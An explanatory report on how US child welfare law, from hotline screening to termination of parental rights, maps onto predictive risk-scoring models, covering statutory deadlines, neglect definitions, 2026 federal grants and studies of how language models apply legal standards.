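# US child welfare law as a specification for risk-scoring models: what can be encoded and what is lost

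## Child welfare decisions and the models that score them

Child welfare law in the United States governs what public agencies and courts may do when someone reports that a parent or caregiver has abused or neglected a child. Most of it is state law. Each state has its own definitions of abuse and neglect, reporting system, and grounds for ending a parent's rights. Federal law influences states mainly by attaching conditions to the funds they receive, and the US Constitution limits what any state may do to a family. The agency that responds to reports is usually called child protective services (CPS), though the name varies from place to place.

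Since 2016 some of these agencies have added predictive risk models, which compute a score from records that government already holds, such as earlier reports about the family. The score estimates how likely some later event is, and a worker sees it when deciding what to do next. Under the statutes that govern the same decision, however, the outcome mostly depends on whether the facts fit a definition, whether the agency tried to help, or whether a deadline has passed. Anyone who builds or buys such a model has to work out how the score relates to those legal tests.

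### One report, from the hotline to a final order

Suppose a teacher calls the state hotline about a seven-year-old who comes to school hungry and says nobody is home at night. The worker who takes the call, usually with a supervisor, decides whether to screen the report in, which sends it for a response, or screen it out, which closes it. The legal test is whether the facts alleged, if true, would meet the state's definition of abuse or neglect, and whether the agency has authority over the person accused. The worker does not have to decide at this stage whether the report is true.

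States differ widely in the share of calls they accept. Agencies nationally accepted 47.1% of referrals in 2024, while Missouri accepted 73.4%, according to federal figures compiled in *When Help Comes Home, Part 4* (Project Milk Carton, 2026). Some of that gap may come from what each hotline counts as a referral. Even so, the teacher's call could open a case in one state and be screened out in another.

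An accepted report does not always lead to an investigation. Many states have a second track, the family assessment, in which a worker reviews what the family needs and makes no finding about whether maltreatment took place. All Virginia News' *About 1 in 13 Virginia CPS referrals in fiscal 2026* (2026) gives the count for one state over one year, taken from the state's public dashboard:

| Virginia, July 2025 to June 2026 | Number | Share of all referrals |
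|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 105,145 | 100% |
| Accepted | 40,859 | 38.9% |
| Investigated | 8,090 | 7.7% |
| Founded | 2,512 | 2.4% |

"Founded" means the investigator concluded that the abuse or neglect took place. The 32,769 accepted reports that were not investigated generally went to a family assessment.

If the teacher's report does go to an investigator, that worker visits the home, talks to the child and the parents, and decides whether abuse or neglect happened and whether the child is safe now. The first answer does not determine the second. A founded report may involve a child who is no longer in danger, and an investigator may fear for a child without being able to show that anyone abused or neglected them.

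If the investigator thinks the child cannot stay at home, the agency asks a judge for an order. In an emergency, it can take the child first and go before a judge within days. A court makes the decisions from then on. For the federal government to share the cost of foster care, a judge must typically find that staying home is contrary to the child's welfare and that the agency made reasonable efforts to prevent the removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* (2026). Federal funding also depends on an income test applied to the home the child came from. ASPE (2026), the planning and evaluation office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), notes that the income limit still follows each state's welfare standard of July 1996. Only about a third of children in foster care received a federally supported maintenance payment in an average month of fiscal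 2024, but state statutes commonly require the same judicial findings for every child.

The law on removal also changes. In *Texas remakes foster care system to champion parental rights*, Langford (2026) reported in July that recent court rulings and new statutes had made it harder for Texas to take children from their homes. A model trained on earlier Texas removals would reproduce decisions courts made under the old rules.

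The next step is the adjudication, a trial-like hearing at which the agency must prove that the child was abused or neglected under the statute's definitions. If it succeeds, the judge decides where the child will live for now and approves a case plan. For the family in the example, the plan might include evening childcare, help with food, and treatment if drinking turns out to explain the empty house. During this period the agency must make reasonable efforts to reunite the family, with exceptions for cases such as those in which a parent has killed or gravely injured a child.

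Federal law requires a permanency hearing no later than 12 months after a child enters foster care. At the hearing, the judge decides the long-term plan: return home, adoption, guardianship, or life with a relative. Once a child has spent 15 of the most recent 22 months in foster care, the agency must ordinarily ask the court to terminate the parents' rights. It may choose not to if a relative is caring for the child, if it documents a compelling reason why termination would not serve the child, or if it failed to provide the services in the case plan. Some families get their children back well before this point, and their cases close. Others go to a termination trial, where the court can permanently end the legal relationship between parent and child.

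### Parents' rights and the child's interests

At a trial to terminate parental rights, a court must apply two bodies of law in a fixed order, starting with the one that protects the parent. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a state must prove its case for termination by at least clear and convincing evidence, and that a court may not assume that parent and child have opposing interests until the state has shown that the parent is unfit. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), a dispute over grandparents' visits, the Court held that a judge may not override a fit parent's decision merely because the judge thinks another arrangement would be better for the child.

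The second body of law, the best-interests standard, governs what happens to the child. A judge decides which arrangement best serves the particular child, usually by weighing factors listed in a statute. These include the child's age and health, ties to parents and siblings, the stability of each available home, and sometimes the child's wishes. Judges apply the standard to placement, visits and the permanency plan. In termination cases, they ordinarily apply it only after finding a ground of unfitness.

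The order matters for anyone designing a score. A model that accurately estimated how well each child would do at home and in an adoptive family would be relevant to the best-interests question but not to unfitness, because a parent does not become unfit when a better home exists elsewhere. *Santosky* forbids a court from going straight to that comparison.

### From records to a score

The builder of a predictive risk model starts with several years of past referrals, with one row for each child in each referral. Each row holds the predictors, which are facts the agency could have looked up on the day of the call, such as the child's age, the number of earlier reports, and in some places court, jail or behavioral health records. The builder then adds a column for the target variable, which records whether some event followed, such as a new report within six months, a founded investigation,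 or a removal within two years.

A fitting procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the past pattern of yes and no. Logistic regression is one of the plainest methods. It turns the predictors x₁, x₂ and so on into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The b's are the weights. In an invented model with b₀ = −3, each earlier referral adds 0.4, and being under one year old adds 0.7. An infant with two earlier referrals gets −3 + 0.8 + 0.7 = −1.5, a probability of about 18%. An older child with no earlier referrals gets −3, or about 5%. Newer methods let the predictors interact in more complicated ways, but their inputs and outputs have the same form.

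For a long time, most work in this field stayed close to that formula. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms*, reviewed 50 publications on US child welfare algorithms and found that 28 used generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, and 13 used supervised machine learning. They also noted that cases of severe abuse are statistical outliers, and that regression models that fit the average case well tend to do badly on outliers. A simple model may therefore be least reliable for the children the public most wants a hotline to identify.

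Workers rarely see a raw probability. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the screener sees a score from 1 to 20. The agency sets a threshold, a score at which the tool recommends or triggers some action. If Virginia used a score to choose which referrals to investigate, it would need to set the threshold at the top 7.7% of scores to match its number of investigations in fiscal 2026. Setting it at the top 10% would add about 2,400 investigations a year. The model can rank the referrals, but the agency has to choose the threshold, and that choice depends on how many investigators it has and how it weighs a missed case against an unnecessary investigation.

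Founded maltreatment is a difficult target variable because only investigated reports end as founded or unfounded. Of Virginia's 105,145 referrals, 97,055 have no finding. A builder would have outcomes for only about one referral in 13, and workers would already have picked those out as serious. This is one reason builders often predict a proxy, which is another recorded event that stands in for harm.

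### The tools agencies use

Most agencies still use a manual risk assessment, a questionnaire that a caseworker fills in, with fixed questions and weights. The answers add up to a score that puts the family in a band such as low, moderate or high. Allegheny County DHS's *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024) gives Structured Decision Making, a widely used set of such forms, as an example and calls all these assessments "operator driven", meaning that the result depends on what the worker enters.

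*Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), calls these forms slow to complete, open to human error and influence, and of "minimal predictive accuracy". ACF, the part of HHS that funds state child welfare programs, makes this judgment while arguing for a replacement. With a form, unlike with many predictive models, a parent's lawyer can read the questions and see how many points each answer earned.

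In 2016, Allegheny County began using the first well-known predictive model in a child welfare hotline. The tool estimates the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years, and the screener weighs that estimate along with the caller's account. According to the county's paper, Los Angeles County and the Colorado counties of Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas were using similar decision aids by 2024.

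Other models are used after an investigation opens. Los Angeles County DCFS's *Risk Stratification Methodology Report* (2022) describes one that helps supervisors see which open investigations need attention when they have too many to watch closely. The economist Jason Baron, who has studied a similar tool in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, told the news site StateScoop that a high score there is a prompt to look harder at a family, not an instruction to remove the child. Researchers have also tested scores in randomized trials. In the trial reported in *Better Together?* (2025), the workers who allocated investigations received the scores.

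Placement tools help decide where a child should live after removal. They go back at least to 1986, when a system named PLACECON began to advise workers on the type of placement. Of the 50 publications in the review by Saxena and colleagues, 28 dealt with predicting the risk of future maltreatment, 15 with recommending a placement, and only two with matching a child to particular foster parents. Placement tools come closer to the best-interests standard than a hotline score does, since they at least compare options for a given child. Their builders still choose what counts as a successful placement.

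Much of what an agency knows about a family is recorded only in caseworkers' notes, not in numbered fields. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, set out the argument that risk forms oversimplify complicated cases and that the notes might restore some of the context. They tested this by training models with and without the notes. A language model can also summarize a file or find every mention of, say, a grandmother who takes the child on weekends. But it can only use what the caseworker chose to write down, and agencies have been wary of giving such systems confidential files. Indiana's child services department said in December 2026 that its confidentiality policies still limited its use of AI, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026).

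More child welfare agencies have considered predictive models than have used them. By 2021, agencies in at least 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered them, according to the ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*. Some agencies adopted a model and then dropped it. Illinois did so in 2017, and Oregon announced in 2022 that it would stop using its hotline model. Use still appeared limited in December 2025, when 21 state and local agencies attended an ACF roundtable. Only four of the states represented had counties using such models, according to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* The four were California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Oregon. Given its 2022 announcement, Oregon may have kept or reinstated a tool, or the list may have been out of date, so its inclusion is weak evidence of a model in daily use.

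Idaho, the clearest recent addition, planned a pilot for January 2026 and a statewide launch in March, with three modules for intake, supervision and mapping family relationships. A 2026 advocacy handout kept by the North Carolina General Assembly describes the model as deployed statewide.

### The federal push of 2026

The roundtable followed an executive order of November 2025 in which President Trump directed ACF to expand states' use of technology in child welfare, including predictive analytics. ACF published its issue brief on March 5, 2026. The brief recommends predictive models for screening hotline calls, supervising open investigations, monitoring children who stay at home, assigning staff, recruiting foster families, and matching children to them. It cites randomized and quasi-experimental studies as evidence that the tools have "the potential to improve child safety" and reduce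 disparities, a more cautious claim than the brief's general enthusiasm might suggest. Linda Spears, who heads the Child Welfare League of America, a coalition of agencies, was less enthusiastic in Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare*. She said that a tool could be useful but would not fix every cause of poor decisions in a field short of workers.

In May, ACF (2026) announced $6 million for pilots, which it expects could help agencies divert low-risk families from the system and reach high-risk children sooner. Under ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), only state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies could apply, for $400,000 to $600,000 over three years, and they did not have to contribute their own money. Recipients must design and test a model, fit it into staff's existing work, involve families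 and community groups, evaluate the results and share them with other agencies. They may not spend the grant on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including research.

For the period after a model goes live, the notice also requires the agency to explain how it will recalibrate the model by re-examining the weights, how it will set and evaluate risk thresholds, and when staff may override the result on clinical grounds. The agency must consider whether a threshold is "appropriate for the jurisdiction". That could mean suited to local caseloads, to local rates of harm, or to the state's legal definition of neglect, and these readings would lead to different thresholds.

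ACF awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to test predictive analytics in child welfare, after receiving 21 applications from 20 jurisdictions. *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, an August 2026 notice on the federal technical-assistance site OFA Peer TA, lists the recipients as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. According to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, some projects will triage hotline calls and others will work on placements, permanency or paperwork. Alex Adams, the HHS assistant secretary who runs ACF, told StateScoop that all ten projects concern "decision support, not decision making".

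Indiana is building a tool to match foster children with families, and staff will be able to override its suggestions. The Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) gives September 30 as the pilot's start date. Nebraska wants a broader, statewide platform to support decisions on intervention, placement, reunification and services. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) says the state will develop and maintain the system itself instead of relying on an outside vendor. That could later help a parent who wants to know how a score was produced, since no company would be there to claim trade secrets.

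The grants are small, at about $200,000 a year for each recipient. More money may come from a separate, standing federal match that is open to every state. Under the statute, as published by Justia, the federal government pays 50% of what a state spends on planning, designing, developing or installing a statewide child welfare data system. Adams has said that states can use federal matching funds for predictive models now, without waiting for another round of grants. In June ACF also eased a worry about replacing federally funded software. The Children's Bureau's *Clarifying Duplication in Modular Modernization, Replacement, and Data Readiness Efforts* (2026) tells states that a replacement is not automatically an improper duplicate, and encourages them to rebuild their systems with predictive analytics in mind.

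ACF's grant notice favors, among other projects, models that identify children who qualify for federally funded prevention services. The law offers those services to children at imminent risk of entering foster care, so this project, unlike the others on the list, involves a legal test that is itself a forecast, and agencies record the event being forecast. The screener taking the teacher's call, by contrast, may see a score of 17 out of 20, computed from what happened to other families, but must decide whether hunger and an empty house at night, if the teacher is right about them, amount to neglect under the statute. Later, a judge will have to decide whether the agency tried hard enough to help, whether the parent is unfit, and what would be best for this child. Which of these legal requirements can a score represent?

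## Breaking a statute into requirements that can be tested

To encode a child welfare statute, someone must first split it into single requirements, each narrow enough that a reader can state what would satisfy it. This takes care, because one sentence of the federal foster care statute can contain a deadline, a list of matters to review and a right to a hearing. A model might encode the deadline but have no way to represent the right to a hearing.

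Most requirements take one of seven forms, and the table gives an example of each. The example for burden of proof comes from *Santosky v. Kramer*. The others come from the federal statute, as printed in the Social Security Administration's *Definitions*, and from its implementing regulations, in the Administration for Children and Families' *45 CFR Part 1356*.

| Form | Example | Where the law states it |
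|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The child has a permanency hearing within 12 months of entering foster care | 42 U.S.C. 675(5)(C) |
| Definition with elements | A "candidate for foster care" is at imminent risk of entering care but can stay safely at home or with kin if the family gets certain services | 42 U.S.C. 675(13) |
| Burden of proof | The state must prove its case for termination by at least clear and convincing evidence | *Santosky v. Kramer* |
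| Factor list | A six-monthly review covers the child's safety, the need for the placement, compliance with the case plan, and progress on the problems behind the removal | 42 U.S.C. 675(5)(B) |
| Order of preference | The agency must consider return home, adoption, guardianship and a relative before any other permanent arrangement | 45 CFR 1356.21(h)(3) |
| Duty on the agency | The agency must make reasonable efforts to prevent an unnecessary removal | 45 CFR 1356.21(b) |
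| Right to a procedure | Procedural safeguards protect parents' rights when the agency removes a child, changes a placement or decides about visits | 42 U.S.C. 675(5)(C)(ii) |

A requirement's form suggests what a program would have to do. For a deadline, it compares two dates. For a definition, it checks whether all the elements are met. A burden of proof sets how sure the judge must be of the facts about a family, but is not itself one of those facts. An agency meets a procedural right by taking an action, such as holding a hearing, whatever the family's risk score.

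Some agencies already break legal definitions into elements for their own staff. An undated chart from the Missouri Department of Social Services does this for grounds for termination and lists the evidence for each element. One element, that the child was under a year old when the agency filed its petition, is easy to compute from a date of birth. Another, from the same kind of legal definition, concerns a parent's inability to do something and is not easy to compute. For that element, the chart lists medical reports, letters and phone calls from prison, and any occasion when someone denied the parent a visit.

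The builder also has to check that the copy of the statute is accurate. Federal law reserves a long-term plan called "another planned permanent living arrangement" for older children. The Social Security Administration's copy gives the minimum age as 14, while a printing of the U.S. Code gives 16. Anyone who coded from the wrong copy would apply the wrong rule to every 14- and 15-year-old in care.

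### Rules and standards

Lawyers also sort requirements into rules and standards. A rule fixes the answer in advance. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) gives the example of a ban on driving above 25 miles per hour, which applies whatever the circumstances. A ban on driving at excessively high speeds in bad weather is a standard, because someone has to judge what was excessive in the circumstances. The 12-month hearing requirement is a rule. "Compelling reason," "reasonable efforts" and many of the terms states use to define neglect are standards.

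The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules usually cost more to create and standards cost more to apply. *The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) shows why rules cost more to create, using an imaginary ordinance that fines landowners $400 if they do not clear the sidewalk after a snowfall. The ordinance is harsh on a landowner when the snow stops at two in the morning, and it does not specify whether a thin layer of ice counts as snow. A legislature writing a rule about leaving children alone would have the same trouble. It could set an age and a number of hours, but it would then have to consider the ten-year-old with a grandmother next door and the thirteen-year-old who cannot use a phone.

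Sheppard treats the usual view, that programmers can encode rules but not standards, as a rule of thumb with exceptions on both sides. A rule may depend on a fact that no machine can easily detect, such as the number of fish of one species in a particular stretch of water. A standard is vague enough to allow several readings, and people who want to automate it will be drawn to the one that is easiest to compute. For "reasonable care" in accident law, that reading is average conduct, although few lawyers think reasonable means average. For "neglect" in child welfare, it is whatever investigators have recorded as neglect in the past. This change would not require amending the statute, so it could easily go unnoticed.

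### Can machine learning carry a standard?

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) argue that lawmakers will no longer need to choose between rules and standards. Software would turn a legislature's goal into "micro-directives", instructions that each fit one person in one situation, giving people the certainty of a rule and the flexibility of a standard. At a child abuse hotline, the screener would get a specific instruction for each call. But the legislature would have to state its goal far more exactly than child welfare statutes do now. For example, software whose only goal was never to miss an abused child would send an investigator to every family reported.

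A second group of writers expects models to learn the standards themselves. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, points out that people use standards to handle situations nobody foresaw, and argues that a model could learn to do the same from how courts have applied them. According to *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), which quotes Kaplow, this would change when most of the work is done, because a standard would take a lot of work to teach to a model but little to apply afterwards.

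Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, object that computed commands to particular people would replace law, not improve it. They accept that general rules are partly arbitrary, since a legislature could usually have drawn the line elsewhere. But an official can cite a general rule as the reason for a decision, whereas an official passing on a computed command has no such reason to give, and the public has nobody to hold responsible for the command's content. Endicott and Yeung would still allow computed decisions in parts of government that do not need general rules or human judgment.

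Another objection, a technical one, is that training a model involves chance, whereas ordinary software follows if/then instructions (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022, *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*). A finished model normally gives the same output for the same input, but a model retrained on a different subset of the same data may score the same person differently. In child welfare, retraining could therefore push a family over a threshold when nothing about the family or the law had changed.

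To test how language models handle legal standards, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the length of a traffic stop or the number of hours a 12-year-old can be home alone. They also surveyed 500 people, about half on what was reasonable and the rest on what was ideal. The models' answers generally tracked people's but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favor the government, which is the parent's opponent in a child welfare case. The questions gave almost no context, so the study measures the models' default answers more than their ability to judge a particular family.

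Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, gave models much more material. They collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images, documents and the relevant law, and tested models on 128 of them. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's actual judgment and two flawed ones. One flawed judgment applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and the other relied on grounds without legal support. The four commercial models' answers were closer to the court's judgment than to either flawed one in 84% to 94% of cases. The best of these models, GPT-5.6, erred in eight cases, and in seven of them its answer was closest to the judgment that ignored the circumstances. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also one of the four, erred in twelve cases, which split seven to five between the two flawed judgments, too evenly to show a tendency. Three open-weight models did worse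 and mostly erred toward unsupported grounds.

The legal scholar Eric Posner has found a similar rigidity in AI models, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which reports on his April 2026 lecture. In one experiment, human judges in a war crimes case were slightly more lenient or severe depending on how sympathetic the defendant was, while the AI model followed the law regardless. In a second experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute, the models were consistent and made no mistakes, unlike the judges. Posner compared the models to law students, who also tend to apply the law rigidly.

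These results support the fairly strong claim that language models, given the facts in words, can apply many standards much as people do. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) argues that they already improve on current methods enough to justify careful use in legal practice. The predictive risk models used at hotlines, however, never compare the facts with the words of a standard, so improvements in language models do not make their scores judgments about neglect.

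### Five questions

Five analytical questions help to work out what happens when someone encodes a provision, because knowing whether it is a rule or a standard is not enough. No court or statute prescribes these questions.

1. Does the provision state a condition that has an answer? "Within 12 months" does. Whether a court consulted a child "in an age-appropriate manner" is harder to answer yes or no.
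2. Does the agency have the facts on record when it makes the decision? A model cannot use a conversation that nobody wrote down, or the result of a treatment program that the parent has yet to start.
3. Does the number measure the same thing as the provision? A count of days in foster care measures time in foster care. The probability of a future removal does not measure whether a parent has neglected a child.
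4. Does the law allow a decision maker to trade this condition against other considerations? A judge weighing best-interests factors may let one outweigh another. A judge who finds no ground for termination cannot make up for that with an excellent adoptive home.
5. Can the parent dispute the answer? A parent can challenge a wrong date by producing a court order. Disputing a weight in a statistical model takes a different kind of evidence, and probably an expert.

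Child welfare records often give an inadequate account of the facts. After studying an agency that served about 900 families for eight months, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues warn in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) that public agencies often collect administrative data poorly and define outcomes inconsistently. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023), a later study of caseworkers' notes, found that some factors that shaped decisions were hard to quantify, including close surveillance of parents and parents' lack of say in the process. These factors also changed during a case, so a score from one date could give an incomplete picture.

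Any model that adds up weighted facts, as logistic regression does, can let another fact make up for a missing legal requirement. Suppose the law requires two conditions, and a model gives one point for each and recommends action at two points. This model matches the law exactly. If the builder adds one point for an earlier referral, the model will also recommend action for a family that has an earlier referral but meets only one condition, even though the law forbids it. The builder can prevent this by checking the required conditions separately and using the score only for families that meet them.

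A requirement is preserved if it passes on all five counts, because the program then applies the same test as the law. It is distorted if the number measures something else or if one fact can make up for a missing condition, because the program then applies a different test under the same name. It is lost if nothing in the model corresponds to it. A single provision can have parts in all three groups, so it helps to divide the statute into separate requirements first.

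### The 15-of-22-months rule

The Adoption and Safe Families Act of 1997 sets a deadline for petitions to terminate parental rights, which is one of the easiest requirements to encode. Its 15-month count starts on the date of the first court finding of abuse or neglect, or 60 days after the child is removed from home, whichever comes first.

Suppose an agency removes a child on 1 March 2025 and a court finds neglect on 20 April. The count starts on 20 April because the finding came before the 60-day date, 30 April. Under the federal regulation, the agency must file by the end of the fifteenth month, which is 20 July 2026. The regulation excludes from the count trial home visits, in which the child goes home while the case stays open, and periods when the child has run away. A two-month trial home visit would move the deadline to 20 September.

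A program needs only a few lines to do this:

start = the earlier of the first court finding and the removal date + 60 days

months counted = months in foster care since the start, within the last 22 months, minus trial home visits and runaway episodes

The petition is due when the months counted reach 15. There is nothing to predict, so the program doesn't need machine learning. A model trained on past filing dates would be worse because it would also learn from late filings.

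A careless programmer could still miscalculate the deadline. Counting from the removal would produce a deadline of 1 June 2026, seven weeks early. Counting every day in the agency's legal custody could wrongly include the trial home visit, since the child may still be in custody during it.

The 22-month window also has odd effects when a child leaves foster care and comes back. The regulation requires agencies to add the separate stays together. If a child spends nine months in care, six at home after the agency has closed the placement, and then returns to care, the count reaches 15 six months after the return. If the child had spent eight months at home, the count would reach 14 and stay there until the child had been back for 15 months, because each new month in care would push an old one out of the window.

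The program must also record when the agency has relied on an exception. If the agency does not file because an exception applies, the regulation does not require it to apply the rule to that child again. Without this record, the program would keep sending alerts that the law does not require.

Once those details are right, encoding preserves the time limit, because a count of months measures what the statute describes. The condition is either met or not, and court and placement records should contain the dates needed to decide. A parent's progress in treatment does not change the count, and a parent who thinks the agency has miscounted can check the dates.

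### What the calendar leaves open

When the count reaches 15, the agency may still choose not to file if a relative is caring for the child, there is a compelling reason not to file, or the agency has not provided the family with needed services.

Care by a relative is the easiest exception to check, since the placement record should name the caregiver and the relationship. But the statute makes this exception "at the option of the State", so even when a program can show that a child lives with a grandmother, someone at the agency must still decide whether to file. A state could turn the option into a rule that a program could apply by choosing never to file in such cases, but it would also have to define "relative". In a memo to agencies, ACYF (2021), the federal office that houses the Children's Bureau, described this exception as covering "fictive kin", people who are close to a child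 without being related. A field with the options "relative" and "non-relative" might therefore misclassify a godmother.

"Compelling reason" is a deliberately open standard. The regulation gives four non-exhaustive examples. One, that the child is an unaccompanied refugee minor, is close to a yes-or-no fact. Another, that no grounds for termination exist, depends on the state's whole law of parental unfitness. Fifteen months in foster care do not by themselves prove a parent unfit, so the agency may have no grounds to put in a petition. ACYF adds that the agency should consider the child's key attachments. A fourteen-year-old who visits a parent every week and does not want to be adopted could have a compelling reason that a toddler in another case does not.

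The agency must document its reason in the case plan, where a court can review it. A program can check that the document exists, but that check does not show whether a recorded reason is compelling or whether there is a reason that no one recorded. A predictive model could estimate how often caseworkers recorded a reason for similar children. Replacing the exception with that estimate would distort the exception, because the estimate describes what caseworkers usually do, not what would serve this child. A language model could read the whole file and produce an argument about whether there is a compelling reason. But if its errors favored the statute's default, as those of most of the commercial models did in the tests by Tu and colleagues, they would favor filing, the outcome that the exceptions exist to prevent.

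The exception for missing services looks easier to automate. The case plan lists services with dates, and the agency should have a record of what it delivered. Suppose a plan scheduled evening childcare from June 2025, the agency made a referral that month, and the provider had no place until February 2026. A program could find that eight-month gap, which would help a parent whose caseworker had overlooked it. But if the database recorded only the referral, the program would count the service as delivered. The program also could not determine whether the childcare was necessary for a safe return. The statute leaves that judgment to the state, which may be reluctant to declare that it failed to provide something essential. The broader question of whether the agency tried hard enough falls under its duty to make reasonable efforts.

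An alert on 20 September should therefore report that the time has run out and list the exceptions for someone to check. An alert that only gave an instruction to file would apply the statute's time limit without the conditions attached to it.

### The dispute over the deadline

Saxena and colleagues report widespread criticism of how quickly the deadline leads to termination, and describe the 1997 Act as a shift toward child safety and away from reuniting families regardless of past abuse or neglect. One objection is that the same 15 months apply to parents in different situations. A parent who waits five months for a place in drug treatment has ten left to recover and show that the recovery will last. A parent serving an 18-month sentence may still be in prison when the agency has to file. The exceptions can help both parents, but only if agency staff use them.

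The argument for the deadline begins with the child's need for a permanent home. In the Federal Register (2000), HHS explained that the Act made safety the paramount concern, and that its time limits for hearings and termination petitions were meant to promote permanency. Fifteen months is more than a sixth of a seven-year-old's life. Without a deadline, an overworked agency could leave a case unresolved, and the child would not know where they were going to live. The deadline forces the agency to decide whether to file a termination petition, and the exceptions allow it not to file.

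A model might estimate how long each parent needs and set personal deadlines, giving one parent nine months and another two years. Casey and Niblett have this sort of micro-directive in mind, and it might fit some families better than the present 15-month rule. But under the present rule, a parent can work out the date from a court order and plan for it. A parent given nine months would have to challenge the forecast, probably before having had the time to prove it wrong.

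## Choosing what the model predicts

Court and placement records show how long a child has been in foster care, but no record shows as directly whether a parent neglected a child. An agency's database holds calls, findings, services and court orders, nearly all of which record what officials did about a family. The builder of a risk model has to choose one of these as the target variable, although the screener has to decide whether the call describes abuse or neglect.

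### What counts as neglect

The Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act (CAPTA), a federal law that attaches conditions to grants for state child protection programs, sets a minimum definition of child abuse and neglect. *CAPTA, Definitions*, a chapter of ACF's policy manual, gives it as "any recent act or failure to act" by a parent or caretaker that results in death, serious physical or emotional harm, or sexual abuse or exploitation, or that presents an imminent risk of serious harm.

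That sentence contains several conditions. A parent or caretaker must have acted or failed to act, and must have done so recently, although the definition gives no number of days. The act or failure must have led to serious harm or created a risk of it. The manual gives the example of a child raped by someone other than the parent. Under CAPTA this is child abuse by the parent if it happened because the parent failed to act. The child's injuries would be the same whether or not the parent was at fault, so nobody could tell from a medical record alone whether the parent had committed abuse.

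Imminent risk is the only part of the definition that concerns future harm, so it seems best suited to a predictive model. But the risk must come from an act or a failure to act. A parent's youth, poverty or childhood in foster care may help predict later harm, yet none of these is something the parent did to the child or failed to do for them.

States build on this minimum in different ways. Texas rewrote its definition of neglect in 2021 with H.B. 567. The old test was whether a parent had exposed a child to a "substantial risk" of harm. Now the conduct must show "blatant disregard" for its consequences, and it must either harm the child or create an "immediate danger" to the child's physical health or safety. The older phrase survives in some of the specific forms of neglect the statute lists (Child Welfare Information Gateway, *Definitions of Child Abuse and Neglect*, 2025), so a programmer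 could not update the old rules by swapping one phrase for the other. Failing to get medical care for a child, for instance, is still neglect if it presents a substantial risk of death, disfigurement or bodily injury.

Suppose the teacher who called about the hungry seven-year-old lived in Texas. Failing to provide food that a child needs to stay healthy is neglect there, unless the main cause is "financial inability". This exception does not apply if the parent refused an offer of relief services. A mother who runs out of money before the end of the month has therefore not neglected her child under this clause, but she might have if she had turned down help with food. Leaving the child home alone at night falls under a different clause, which covers leaving a child in a situation that calls for more judgment than the child has. That clause requires an injury or a substantial risk of immediate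 harm, but it has no exception for poverty, so it makes no difference that the mother works nights and cannot afford a sitter.

In July 2024, ACF told agencies that more than half the states exempt financial inability from their definitions. A state may do so as long as its definition still meets the CAPTA minimum. But hotline screeners may not apply an exemption that is in the statute. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, commissioned by a legislative committee and published in October 2026, lists common criticisms of the state's intake process, including that the screening criteria are narrower than the statute and that neglect screening fails to distinguish poverty from neglect. Kentucky's screeners use a Structured Decision Making form, so an agency's practice can depart from its statute even without a predictive model.

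When a legislature changes a definition, it also changes what the agency's records mean. *And the Pendulum Swings* (Greenamyre, 2026) reports that Texas removed nearly 20,000 children in 2017 and 9,623 in 2022, the year after the new definition. The new definition cannot explain the whole drop, because four of those years passed before it took effect and Texas was making other reforms at the same time. Still, if referrals had stayed level, a model calibrated on the 2017 removals would have predicted about twice as many as took place in 2022.

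The same problem makes it hard to tell whether the change was safe. Officials apply the same statute when they decide whether neglect caused a death, so, as Greenamyre points out, the number of confirmed deaths could fall simply because the legal standard is higher. Confirmed deaths from abuse or neglect in Texas fell from 235 in 2019 to 164 in 2023. In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1106* amended the definitions again to exclude a parent's refusal to affirm a child's perception of their gender or a child's sexual orientation. A builder working under the state's new federal grant who wants ten years of training data will have to use cases that the agency decided under at least three definitions.

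### How Allegheny County chose its target

Pennsylvania law divides reports into two classes. A "child protective services" report alleges abuse or severe neglect, and the county must begin an investigation within 24 hours. These made up 17% of Allegheny County's reports in 2015, according to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). The rest are "general protective services" reports, which screeners may close without an investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool supports decisions only on these reports, and the teacher's call would probably be one of them.

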